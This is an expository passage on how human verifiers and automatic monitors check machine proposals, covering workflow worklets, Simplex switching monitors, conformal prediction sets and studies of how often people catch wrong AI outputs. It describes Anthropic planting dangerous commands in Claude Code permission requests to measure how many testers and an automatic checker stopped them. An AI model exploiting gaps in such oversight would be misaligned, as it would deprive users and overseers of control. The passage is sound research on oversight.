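Researchers on office workflow have worked out in detail how to swap in a different procedure. Workflow software passes a case from task to task according to a model that someone drew in advance. *Worklets* (Adams, ter Hofstede and colleagues, 2006) describes an addition that lets YAWL, an open-source system of this type, replace single tasks with stored processes.

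A worklet is a small, complete process that does the work of one task. When a case reaches a task that the designer has marked for replacement, the software takes that task out of the main process and uses the case's data and a tree of rules to choose a worklet. It copies the data into the worklet, runs it, and copies the results back when it finishes. The main process then continues. If no worklet fits, the task runs in its ordinary form.

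In a simplified hospital example, a patient has a rash and a heart rate of 190. The rules select the worklet for treating a rash. A staff member who thinks the heart rate is more urgent presses a button to reject the selection, which alerts an administrator. The administrator adds a rule for heart rates of 190 or more and can replace the running worklet with one that treats the heart rate. So the person who sees the error has to wait for someone else to fix it. That may be acceptable in an office, but an emergency department would need the heart-rate worklet ready for staff to choose themselves.

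The same team, Adams, ter Hofstede and colleagues, extended the method to steps that go wrong. *Dynamic and Context-Aware Process Adaptation* covers tasks that fail, miss a deadline, lack a resource or break a constraint, as well as outside events that affect a case. The stored response can suspend, restart or cancel work, and can run a worklet to make up for the problem's effects. One example is a concert in a stadium. If the organisers have sold fewer than three-quarters of the seats, the software suspends the show and runs a worklet that cancels the stadium, books a theatre and tells the fans, then lets the show continue. If sales are below half, it moves the concert to a small venue, and if they are below a fifth, it cancels the show.

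If the show is suspended first, the old plan can't go ahead while the new one is being worked out. Cancelling the stadium undoes what the old plan had already started. Refund alternates also need to undo the proposal if it has already taken effect. If a refusal letter has gone out, the "replace" alternate has to withdraw the letter as well as send a new kettle. Adams and colleagues support their method with a working program and worked examples, but they do not measure whether staff who use it make better decisions.

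### When nobody answers or nothing fits

A proposal that waits for a verifier needs a time limit and a planned action for when the time runs out. Adams and colleagues reviewed how commercial workflow products of the mid-2000s handled this. FLOWer could complete the task automatically when its deadline expired. IBM's WebSphere MQ Workflow could send the case down a prepared path, notify a chosen person, or do both. At a refund desk, automatic completion would amount to auto-pass. The log should at least mark these cases so that nobody later mistakes them for proposals a clerk read and accepted.

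The best time-out action depends on how much a check saves and how easily the retailer can reverse a mistake. With the larger retailer's figures, a check saves 56 cents on an average request, so if waiting another day costs more than that in goodwill, the retailer should let the proposal through. On the difficult requests, where the software is wrong 30 per cent of the time, a check by equally good clerks saves $5.66, so the retailer can justify holding them for longer. A shop can reverse a mistaken refusal if the customer complains, but it seldom recovers money that it has refunded by mistake.

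The time limit also has to leave room for the planned action. If the shop promises an answer within 48 hours and a supervisor needs four hours, an unanswered case should reach her by hour 44. She also needs a time limit, or the case will wait in another queue. Zhou and colleagues found that existing methods for handling failures in AI agents often lack this kind of structured escalation when the first remedy fails. Their system classifies the failure and looks up a prepared response in a registry, though they tested it in only one case study, on an agent called AutoPR.

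If a verifier is present but no alternate fits, she needs the free override. Adams and colleagues let a person choose a stored response by hand, adapt one on the spot or build a new one, and their software records the response and the circumstances.

A free override has to be nearly as easy to use as the button for a prepared alternate. If typing an arrangement takes five minutes and "replace" takes one click, a busy clerk may send a new kettle to a customer who would have preferred a half refund and a spare base. In the log, the replacement will appear to have worked, and the manager will not learn that an alternate is missing.

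### Simplex, where a monitor makes the switch

Some decisions cannot wait for a person. In the Simplex architecture, a design for control systems such as aircraft and robots, an automatic monitor switches from a complex controller to a simpler, verified one. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program.

Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that is too complex to verify and a slow one that they have proved correct. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, remove or change any item, so a checker only has to confirm that the finished list is in order. If the fast program gets the order wrong or exceeds a time limit, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, whether the unverified sorter is a program or a person.

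Checking an output can be much easier than producing it, as when a program checks that a list is in order instead of sorting it. A monitor often cannot tell whether a complex controller's steering command is correct, but it can work out whether a simple backup controller could still recover after the command. The monitor rejects the command if the backup could not recover, and otherwise accepts it. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight software should keep the aircraft within the range that a secondary controller can handle. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years.

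Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested the design on a rod that a motor has to balance upright, in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. A neural network normally drives the motor, and a conventional controller is the backup. Every two milliseconds, a monitor takes the rod's state *x* (two angles and their speeds) and computes an instability index, *x*ᵀ*Px*. The matrix *P* defines an ellipsoid of states from which the backup should be able to rebalance the rod. The index is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid.

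When the index reaches 1, the monitor hands control to the backup. It returns control to the network only when the index has fallen below 0.1, which stops the two from alternating rapidly. The monitor also checks for fresh output from the network, so the system can handle missed deadlines. After a push in one test, the network began to lose control of the rod. The backup took over and steadied the rod, and the network then resumed control.

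This demonstration is not a guarantee, because Nesti and colleagues had the monitor check only the rod's current state. It should check the predicted next state, since a single bad command could move the rod from a safe state to one beyond recovery. They cited tight timing and a cautiously small ellipsoid as their reasons, and reported that the problem never occurred in their experiments.

A backup can be much less capable than the controller it replaces, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to Simplex. The drawback is that the complex controller may act only where the backup can still recover. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) explains that the complex controller's freedom depends on how closely the certified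 safe region matches the true one. If engineers certify too small a region, the monitor will reject many harmless actions, as a clerk does when *f* is high.

A refund desk has no equation for calculating whether it can still correct a decision, so a monitor cannot replace the clerk. The monitor can, however, enforce exact limits, such as never refunding more than the price paid. The 44-hour time limit also follows the Simplex principle, because it moves the case while the supervisor still has time to act.

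### A travel-pricing system with three levels of correction

*Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives the verifier prepared alternates at several points in one decision. A city-owned tourism company in China uses it daily to price group travel orders under more than 1,000 active policies. Almost all the orders arrive as screenshots of chat messages.

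Before any order arrives, a language model turns each pricing document into a condition tree. The branches are conditions written in ordinary language, such as the size of the group or the season, and each path from the root to a leaf ends in exactly one price specification. Six automatic checks look for missing fields, incompatible units, implausible prices, contradictory rules, unknown service names and badly formed constraints. An operator corrects any tree that fails a check, and the tree cannot set prices until it passes.

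When an order comes in, the model extracts the dates, the group size, the customer and the services requested, such as a cable-car ride. Fixed code finds the bundles that could supply those services and discards trees that do not apply to the customer or the dates. The model then chooses a path through a remaining tree and points to the words in the order that support its choice. Fixed code multiplies the stored price by the quantity and adds up the total, so the model never calculates a price.

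The operator can correct the result at three levels. At the first, the operator chooses another path in the same tree, which is equivalent to taking another branch of the same rule. At the second, the operator chooses another tree, which is equivalent to using a different rule set. At the third, the operator edits the list of services or switches the bundle, and the system prices the corrected order.

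Zhang and colleagues report results from July to December 2025 as a funnel, in which each stage leaves out the orders that needed correction earlier.

| Result | Measured on | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed edits to the list of services ("resource edits") | 3,842 screenshot orders | 1,842 | 47.9% |
| Needed a different bundle | The same 3,842 orders | 108 | 2.8% |
| Needed another tree | The 1,892 orders left | 107 | 5.7% |
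| Had the right unit price | 2,598 product instances in 1,349 orders | 2,214 | 85.2% |
| Had a fatal numeric error | The same 2,598 product instances | 0 | 0% |

The operator had to change the inputs for nearly half the orders. Zhang and colleagues attribute these changes to customers' coordinators, who often leave services out or change them later. They do not count the changes as system errors, but the same category also includes services that the model extracted wrongly, and they do not separate the two.

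The 85.2 per cent accuracy was measured on only 1,349 orders, about 35 per cent of the screenshots. Zhang and colleagues had removed every order that needed a new input, bundle or tree, and then those whose dates or group sizes disagreed with the logged outcome. They also counted a price as right if it matched any logged price for that product in that order. Accuracy on all orders could therefore be considerably lower. They acknowledge that they selected these orders and that accuracy on the full set is hard to measure.

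The absence of fatal numeric errors follows partly from the design. A fatal error is an invalid unit, a total that doesn't add up or a price that no verified leaf supports, and code that only multiplies and adds stored prices should rarely produce one. Keeping arithmetic away from the language model is worth doing because it removes one type of mistake. But the system can still apply a valid price to the wrong customer, and 384 product instances had a wrong unit price without any fatal error.

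Zhang and colleagues say that operators can correct the wrong paths with one click. That helps only if operators notice them, and the paper reports no detection rate. Some discounts depend on documents that the order doesn't mention, such as a military identity card, so an operator who reads only the order can't tell that the price is wrong. The researchers suggest marking these paths as needing additional proof, which would alert the operator to check for it.

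The claims about saved labour are less certain. The paper variously gives the new handling time as under two minutes, about two and about three, compared with roughly ten before. It also says that the order-management team shrank from 15 to 20 people to just three. Yet at ten minutes each, all 3,960 orders in the six months, including those that arrived as Word files, would have taken 660 hours, or about 25 hours a week for the whole team. Faster handling of these orders cannot by itself explain the loss of at least 12 jobs, so the team must have had other work or the figures must cover different things. All the results come from one company, with no comparison group.

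### Exceptions that nobody foresaw

One objection to preparing alternates is that exceptions are, by nature, the cases nobody thought of. Adams and colleagues themselves argue that even in highly structured workplaces it is difficult, if not impossible, to capture every possible sequence of tasks in a fixed model, and that the work keeps changing. A manager who tried to imagine every way a refund could go wrong would write many alternates that nobody used and still miss some failures.

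The procedure above avoids most of this problem because it starts from past corrections. Alternates need to cover only the causes that recur, plus a few rare ones that would be very expensive. At the small shop, the replacement does not fit 14 of the wrong proposals that clerks catch each month. If four of those 14 share a cause, the manager can write an alternate for it. The other ten may never have anything in common, and clerks can handle them with free overrides or referral.

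The travel company's figures give this reply some support. Of the 2,057 orders that needed a new input, bundle or tree, about 90 per cent needed edits to the list of services. Anyone who had read a month of orders could have predicted that the lists would often be wrong, though not which services a particular group would forget to mention. An alternate that corrects an input can therefore handle cases whose details nobody foresaw. The funnel somewhat exaggerates how concentrated the corrections are, because it counts only the first type of correction for each order.

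More evidence comes from medical laboratories that use ripple-down rules to write comments on test results. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* describes a collection that grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Staff spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about ten hours or less in each later year. This fits the idea that common exceptions appear early and rarer ones keep appearing afterwards, though hours can also fall because people get quicker at the job or lose interest. Paul Compton, who helped devise the method, holds a small stake in the company that sells it. Laboratory results are also more uniform than customers' letters.

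The reply is weakest where the causes keep changing. If the shop brings in new products and policies every month, last quarter's corrections may be a poor guide to next quarter's. The manager can check this by tracking what share of overrides clerks enter by hand and how often the reasons repeat. If the share stays high and the reasons rarely repeat, the shop should spend its money on skilled clerks and quick referral instead of more alternates.

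## How many options to show the verifier

Once the small shop has worked through its past corrections, it may have a dozen alternates, and a clerk with a queue will not read twelve buttons for every request. The shop can show her the proposal alone, the machine's three most likely options, a list that gets longer when the machine is less certain, or every option. The choice affects how often the right option is on her screen, how fast she works and how strongly she favors the first option.

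The chance that the right option is visible is the easiest of these to measure. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) used three models to classify household objects photographed from awkward angles, emotions in Reddit comments, and names in Wikipedia sentences. The table gives the share of test items for which each display contains the right answer.

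| Display | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top option only | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
| Top three options | 95.0% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| Set of varying size | 94.1% (1.68 options on average) | 91.8% (2.49) | 98.2% (1.82) |
| Full list | 100% (20 options) | 100% (10) | 100% (20) |

Most of the gain comes from showing a few options instead of one. A set whose size varies from case to case contains the right answer nearly as often as the top three options do, and it gives people less to read.

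A longer list can be worth the extra reading time. If a check at the larger retailer takes a minute and costs 50 cents, two more seconds of reading on each of 1,000 requests costs about $17 a day. The longer list covers that cost if it prevents one $40 error every two days. A single proposal is quickest to check when it is right, but when it is wrong the clerk has to look for a replacement.

The clerk's bias towards the first option is harder to judge. A single proposal leaves the most room for automation bias, because she can accept it with one click and nothing on the screen suggests another answer. A ranked list shows her alternatives but still puts the machine's first choice on top. If clerks tend to pick the top option, they accept more right proposals and also more wrong ones, so *f* and *d* both fall. That is tolerable when the machine's first choice is nearly always right. A full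 list in a fixed order also has a first option, but its position has nothing to do with the case, so any bias towards it only adds error.

Cresswell and colleagues hid the model's ranking from participants, so their trial cannot measure how strongly people favour the option listed first. A shop can measure this by randomly swapping the top two options when the software rates them about equally likely. If clerks choose "replace" in 60 per cent of cases when it comes first and 45 per cent when it comes second, the difference of 15 percentage points is due to position alone.

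### Building a set that grows with uncertainty

Conformal prediction sets how many options to show so that the right one is among them at a chosen rate, called the coverage. It works with any model that gives each option a probability.

Suppose the small shop wants 90 per cent coverage. It draws 99 past requests at random and has a supervisor establish the right decision for each. Each request's score is one minus the probability that the software assigned to the right decision. A probability of 95 per cent gives a score of 0.05 and a probability of 10 per cent gives 0.90, so a higher score means the software was further off.

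Next the shop sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and finds the adjusted quantile. It adds one to the number of cases, multiplies by the coverage, and rounds up if necessary. Here (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the software will show every option that scores 0.85 or less, which means every option with a probability of at least 0.15.

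| Option for a new request | Probability | Score | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Replace | 0.25 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Refund | 0.12 | 0.88 | No |
| Start the product-safety procedure | 0.08 | 0.92 | No |

The clerk sees two options here. If the software gave refusal a probability of 0.93, she would see only refusal. If the four probabilities were 0.30, 0.28, 0.24 and 0.18, she would see all four options.

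The method works because the new request resembles the old ones. The score of its right decision is not yet known, but it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 scores. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the right decision is on the screen. The calculation adds one to account for the new request.

Unlike the confidence thresholds for sending cases to a person, this guarantee doesn't require calibrated probabilities. A poor model still reaches 90 per cent coverage, but with longer lists. The guarantee does require correct answers for the past cases. If the shop treated everything its clerks had accepted as right, the errors they missed would count as successes for the software, making the scores too low and the lists too short.

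### Where the 90 per cent fails

Coverage is an average over all requests. If warranty disputes make up a tenth of the queue, the right option could appear in 45 per cent of them and 95 per cent of everything else, and overall coverage would still be 90 per cent. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that applied papers sometimes wrongly describe the guarantee as "personalized". In the emotions task, Cresswell and colleagues told participants on screen that there was a 92 per cent probability that the answer was among the options listed, although the method guarantees this only across many comments. They also warn that coverage may not hold for the items that get large sets.

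The shop could calculate a separate cut-off for warranty disputes, but it would need enough past disputes. For 90 per cent coverage, the formula gives no usable cut-off with fewer than nine cases, and a small sample gives an unreliable one. Even with 99 cases, the shop's actual coverage will typically be about three percentage points above or below 90, depending on which cases are in the sample. With 999 cases, the difference is about one point.

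The guarantee also fails when the cases change. If the shop starts selling air fryers, or shortens its refund window to 14 days, the software may give right decisions lower probabilities than before and leave them off the screen more often. Hullman and colleagues mention methods that adjust the cut-off as misses are found. These methods require knowing which sets missed the right answer, and a shop finds that out only for the cases it checks.

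Sets do not protect against confident mistakes either. If the software wrongly gave refusal a probability of 0.97 for the cracked kettle, the clerk would see refusal as the only option. The method is allowed to leave the right decision out of the set for 10 per cent of requests, and requests like this can all fall within that 10 per cent.

### Whether people decide better with sets

Cresswell and colleagues tested this in a preregistered trial, meaning that they published their plan before collecting data. They recruited 450 people online and assigned 50 to each combination of the three tasks and three help conditions. Everyone could choose from the full list of categories. Some people had no other help, some also saw the model's top three options, and some also saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the two kinds of suggestion so that they contained the right answer about equally often.

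People shown conformal sets were more accurate than people shown the top three options on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations of individual scores. On the emotions task, they averaged 59.1 per cent against 55.4. They also beat people with no help on every task, by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations. Showing the top three options clearly helped on only two tasks.

The results for time were less consistent. On names, people with conformal sets were much faster than both other groups (0.9 standard deviations). On objects, they had the lowest average time, but the difference could be due to chance. On emotions, people with no help were quickest, perhaps because a suggestion is one more thing to read.

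Accuracy improved most when the set held a single option. In a later comparison that was not preregistered, the researchers lengthened the emotion sets from an average of 2.49 options to 2.77, and accuracy fell to 56.9 per cent. People did about as well as before at any given set size, but they saw fewer sets with one option. So whoever builds the sets should try to keep them short while maintaining the chosen coverage.

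The trial is a limited guide for a refund desk, partly because participants learned the right answer after every response, which clerks rarely do. No group saw only the model's top option, so the trial doesn't establish that a set beats a single proposal. The researchers also replaced one planned dataset, which turned out to contain text in other languages, and used a simpler statistical test than planned. The model's first choice was more accurate than people with any kind of help on both emotions and names, which is a more serious concern for anyone deciding whether to have a human check at all. On emotions it was right 67.2 per cent of the time, eight points better than people with conformal sets.

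### Confining people to the set

Participants in that trial were free to ignore the set, and those with conformal sets chose an answer outside it about as often as the stated coverage implied they should. Software can also prevent people from choosing outside the set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared the two arrangements with 2,751 people, who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. One version required people to choose from a conformal set, while the other added an "Other" option that let them pick any remaining category. People alone were right 76.0 per cent of the time and the classifier 84.8 per cent.

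The confined version produced higher accuracy at every competitive coverage level. This is surprising, because a confined person is certain to be wrong whenever the set lacks the right answer. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain that, in the freer version, people got a case wrong when the set contained the right answer more often than they got one right by leaving a set that lacked it. But those errors seem to include cases where people stayed inside the set and picked the wrong option, which confinement would not have prevented, so the direct comparison of accuracy is better evidence.

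The researchers also chose the coverage level by testing different levels on people, rather than using the conventional 90 per cent. Testing every level separately would take a great many answers, so their method reuses each answer for other levels. They assume that someone who picks the right category from a set of four, for example, would also have picked it from any smaller set that contained it. Nobody can test this assumption directly, because a person who has already seen a photograph can't judge it afresh. But when the researchers scrambled the data to violate the assumption on every image, the level found by one version of the method gave accuracy only 3.8 per cent below the best available.

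*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, extends the idea to a series of linked decisions. In its experiment, 1,600 people played a game of fighting a forest fire on a grid, putting out one burning tile at a time. An AI agent scored every burning tile from 0 to 1, and players could choose only among tiles scoring within a set distance of the best, with a little randomness added. At a distance of 0, the player in effect carries out the agent's choice, and at 1 she can choose any burning tile.

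At the best setting, players did 29.65 per cent better than people without help and 2.31 per cent better than the agent alone. The second figure is more interesting because the agent was already much better than unaided players. But it is small, comes from one toy game, and may be somewhat too high if the researchers picked the best of dozens of settings using the same games they used to measure the gain. A shop could still use the approach by varying how much choice clerks have and keeping the setting with the best results.

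In both experiments, the set contains the machine's highest-ranked options. De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, show that this can be a poor way to choose, because some options are hard for people to tell apart. Suppose the software gives "refund" 0.50, "replace" 0.30 and "refer as possible fraud" 0.20. A clerk always spots fraud, but she cannot tell refund cases from replacement cases and picks between them at random.

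| Options shown | Share of cases decided rightly |
|---|---|
| Refund | 50% |
| Refund, replace | 40% |
| Refund, replace, refer | 60% |
| Refund, refer | 70% |

Conformal prediction can produce only the first three sets, because whenever it shows an option, it also shows every option ranked higher. The best set leaves out "replace", because including it would confuse the verifier more than it would help.

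To find such sets, De Toni and colleagues use people's unaided decisions to estimate how often people mistake each option for each of the others. Their method starts with an empty set and adds options one at a time, each time choosing the one that gives the highest estimated accuracy, until none are left. It does this with only the top-ranked option, then with the top two, and so on, and keeps the set with the highest estimated accuracy overall. That accuracy is always at least as high as the conformal set's estimated accuracy.

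The method can miss the best set, as an example from De Toni and colleagues shows. The best set in that example leaves out the machine's first choice and reaches 60 per cent accuracy, against 49 per cent for the best conformal set. The method always adds the most probable option first, because an option shown alone has an estimated accuracy equal to its probability, and it never removes that option. It would therefore return the 49 per cent set. De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best set is computationally intractable in general, which matters when there are hundreds of options. A shop with six alternates can have a computer try all 63 possible sets. The larger problem is that they tested the method in simulations, some of which used real people's predictions, and not on people choosing from the sets it builds.

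### Options with unequal losses

All these experiments reward accuracy or a game score, and none of them makes one wrong answer much worse than another. Hullman and colleagues argue that coverage does not match what a decision maker needs. A conformal set is designed to usually include the right option, but it does not show which of its options is more likely or how harmful a mistake would be. Their example is a doctor examining a photograph of a patient's skin. Psoriasis may be the more likely diagnosis, but the doctor may do better to follow up as if it were melanoma, because missing a melanoma loses valuable time.

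The request in the earlier table shows how much this can matter. Suppose that choosing wrongly among refusal, replacement and refund costs $40, failing to act on a dangerous item costs $5,000 on average, and running the safety procedure needlessly costs $100.

| Decision | Shown? | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Yes | $414.80 |
| Replace | Yes | $426.80 |
| Refund | No | $432.00 |
| Start the product-safety procedure | No | $92.00 |

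The clerk's list omits by far the best decision, even though the method achieves exactly its stated 90 per cent coverage. With these losses, the safety procedure is worth starting once its probability reaches just under 2 per cent. The shop could raise coverage until options this unlikely appeared, but the clerk would then face a long list on almost every request.

Hullman and colleagues describe one goal that does suit a prediction set, which is to limit the loss in the worst case. They cite a result by Kiyani and colleagues that a person with this goal who knows only the set should find the largest loss each decision could bring if any option in the set might be right, then choose the decision for which that loss is smallest. This doesn't help in the example, because the set has already excluded the danger, and refusing and replacing tie with a largest loss of $40. If the safety procedure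 were always in the set, the person would choose it every time. At a 1 per cent chance of danger, that would cost $99 on average to avoid an expected loss of about $50.

A calibrated probability next to each option would tell the clerk more. If she has no information beyond the software's, she needs only those probabilities and a table of losses to find the decision with the lowest expected loss. If she has read a letter that mentions smoke and the software's estimate did not include it, the 8 per cent is the wrong probability for her to use. Hullman and colleagues accept that people may not use probabilities well, so the theoretical advantage of probabilities is not in itself a reason to avoid sets. The trial by Cresswell and colleagues supports this conclusion for tasks where all errors are equally bad.

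The simplest remedy for the refund desk is to choose the ordinary options by probability and the dangerous ones by expected loss. The software would show the safety procedure whenever its probability exceeded 2 per cent, regardless of the conformal cut-off. If the shop doesn't trust such small probabilities, it can keep that button on the screen permanently. Hullman and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians described using sets to rule out critical conditions before choosing a treatment. Using sets this way is safe only if a critical condition stays in the set until it is very unlikely.

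### When to offer "none of these"

The photograph experiment seems to be only weak evidence against letting clerks choose an option outside the set. Every photograph belonged to one of the 16 categories, so "Other" only opened the rest of a complete list, whereas a customer who wants half her money back and a spare base fits none of the buttons. Participants also had no facts about the photographs that the classifier lacked, but a clerk may have spoken to the customer.

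Whether the option to leave the set is worth having depends on how often people use it well. Suppose the set contains the right decision in 90 per cent of cases, and clerks who may leave it find the right decision in half of the rest. That rescues five cases in every hundred. Suppose they also wrongly leave the set in 4 per cent of the cases where they would otherwise have chosen the right decision from it. That spoils up to 3.6 cases in every hundred, so the option is worth having. If the set contained the right decision in 98 per cent of cases, the same clerks would rescue one case and spoil about four, so confining them to the set would be better. But if failing to rescue a case did ten times as much harm as spoiling one, the option would still be worth having.

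Confinement is therefore reasonable when the list covers every possible answer, coverage is high, mistakes are about equally serious, and the person sees only what the machine sees. Sorting stock photographs for the shop's website might qualify. Refund decisions do not, and neither does any process in which the verifier is responsible for the outcome. It is unfair to hold her responsible for a decision that the screen prevented her from making.

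Where a "none of these" button belongs, clicking it should show the remaining alternates, with the free override below them. The clerk then needs only one extra click to reach a prepared answer that the set left out, and she sees the tested options before she starts typing. The shop should also count how often clerks use the button. If the set is meant to contain the right answer in 90 per cent of cases but clerks reject it in 25 per cent, either the requests have changed or clerks are rejecting it too readily. A supervisor can tell which by deciding a random sample of the rejected cases afresh.

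## Getting the verifier to notice wrong proposals

Prepared alternates and a well-chosen list of options help only if the verifier notices that the proposal is wrong. The larger retailer's clerks notice 70 per cent of wrong proposals, but I made up that figure for the example. In experiments, people caught from less than 14 per cent to nearly 90 per cent of wrong proposals.

### How many wrong outputs people catch

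Researchers usually measure detection by inserting an output they know is wrong. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company did this with 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code, a coding agent that runs commands on the user's computer and asks permission as it works. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it.

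In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked the scores that a panel of language models had given to videos of teaching. The researchers had deliberately made some of the scores wrong. The experts disagreed with 44 per cent of these wrong scores and 10 per cent of the correct ones. Even if a verifier with those rates replaced every error they caught with the right answer, checking would reduce errors only if the machine were wrong in more than about 18 per cent of cases.

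*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reports a test by Gertz and colleagues, who seeded 200 radiology reports with omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms next to suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians edited notes that a language model had drafted. An audit of 50 drafts found one that recorded a splint and a dressing nobody had applied.

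| Task | People | Wrong outputs | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a coding agent's commands | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command per session | 13.6% |
| Check scores for teaching videos | Experts | Planted scores, 2 to 4 points off | 44% |
| Find errors in radiology reports | Senior radiologists | Errors seeded in 200 reports | 89.3% |
| The same | Other specialists and trainees | The same | 80.0% |
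| Rate mammograms with a suggestion | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 suggestions | 19.8% to 45.5% rated correctly |
| Edit drafted discharge notes | 6 physicians | 1 invented procedure | 5 of 6 |

The tasks differ too much to rank the results. Gertz and colleagues' readers only had to find errors, whereas the coding testers were writing software and met the dangerous command as an interruption. The mammogram figures are only rough detection rates, because the same radiologists misrated about a fifth of the images even when the suggestion was right. One invented splint is too little evidence to estimate any rate, though it may matter that the physician who left it in was the least experienced of the six.

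Comparisons within a study are more informative. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 29 per cent of scores that were two points off and 55 per cent of those four points off. Wrong suggestions cut the radiologists' correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent in the least experienced group and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent in the most experienced, so experience helps, but even the most experienced radiologists lost nearly half their accuracy.

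Anthropic also ran its automatic checker on the same 1,053 dangerous commands, and the checker blocked 937. The testers had caught six of the 116 it let through, or about 5 per cent. They did worse on these commands than on the rest, and these are the ones where a second check is most useful.

Anthropic published these figures while arguing for a product change. The testers worked in a test environment where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs, and people may take more care with their own files. The announcement also gives *d* but no false rejection rate, *f*, for the testers or the checker in this experiment.

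### What approval and override rates leave out

An organisation that has never planted an error can judge only from its logs whether its verifiers notice wrong proposals. Medication alerts show how little can be learned from such logs. When a doctor enters a prescription, hospital software may warn of an allergy, a risky combination or a wrong dose, and the doctor can change the order or override the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46.2 and 96.2 per cent of alerts.

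That range doesn't prove that doctors ignore warnings, though people often quote it as if it did. Pharmacists and physicians who reviewed the overrides judged anywhere from 29.4 to 100 per cent of them appropriate. The clearest example in the review comes from Nanji and colleagues, who found that doctors overrode 77.4 per cent of drug-allergy alerts and 78.0 per cent of alerts about patients' kidney function. Reviewers judged 92 per cent of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12 per cent of the kidney ones.

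A high rate of acceptance is just as ambiguous. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, and takes this as a sign that many click without reading. They may, but the rate alone doesn't show it. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9 per cent of requests, while a user who refuses 3 per cent at random will approve 97 per cent and stop only about 3 per cent of the dangerous commands. The planted command is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate.

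The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval. They may read plans more closely because plans come up less often and affect more of the work. Plans may also be wrong more often, or seeing a plan may change what users want.

The number of edits is also a poor measure of whether people notice wrong proposals. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers pilots in which language models drafted replies to patients and clinicians edited nearly every draft before sending it, but an edit that softens the tone counts the same as one that removes a wrong dose. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 44 per cent of the 141 who used AI note-taking said they found errors in 10 to 30 per cent of the notes, a figure that leaves out any errors they missed.

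### Six ways a check fails

A low detection rate can have several causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Telling overworked clerks about automation bias, for example, will not give them more time. The manager can often use the logs to tell the causes apart, if she also has an audit sample or some planted errors.

| What goes wrong | Sign in the records | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
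| Automation bias | Clerks disagree with the software far more often when they decide before seeing its proposal | Have clerks decide first in some cases |
| Alert fatigue | Clerks dismiss one kind of warning within seconds, whatever the case | Withdraw or narrow that warning |
| Missing information | Missed errors cluster where the deciding fact is on another screen | Put the fact beside the proposal |
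| Too little time | Checks get shorter and misses rise as the queue grows | Cap the checks each clerk does |
| Rare errors | Clerks catch familiar errors and miss kinds they have not met for months | Send fewer, riskier cases; plant rare errors |
| No real authority | Clerks note doubts but accept, or supervisors restore most proposals that clerks reject | Let a refusal take effect, without penalty |

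*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides automation bias into errors of commission and errors of omission. A clerk who sees the crack in the kettle and still accepts the proposed refusal makes an error of commission. A clerk who reads that a toaster smoked but does nothing about it because the software proposed an ordinary refund makes an error of omission. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites an experiment with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

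Results from real clinics are less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment with those of doctors who had not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but we can learn little from it about what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong, since a comparison of all the notes could easily miss a few bad decisions.

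Alert fatigue is nearly the opposite habit, in which people learn to dismiss warnings because most they have seen were useless. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers examined 382 alerts for 20 medicines whose warnings doctors often overrode, and found only 28 clinically relevant, about one in 14. The remedy is to remove bad warnings rather than ask doctors to concentrate harder. Poly and colleagues suggest starting with the types that doctors usually override for good reason, such as duplicate drugs and known allergies. Removing a type altogether would lose the few useful warnings in it, so it is safer to narrow the conditions that trigger it, for instance by dropping the allergy alert when the patient has already taken the drug without harm.

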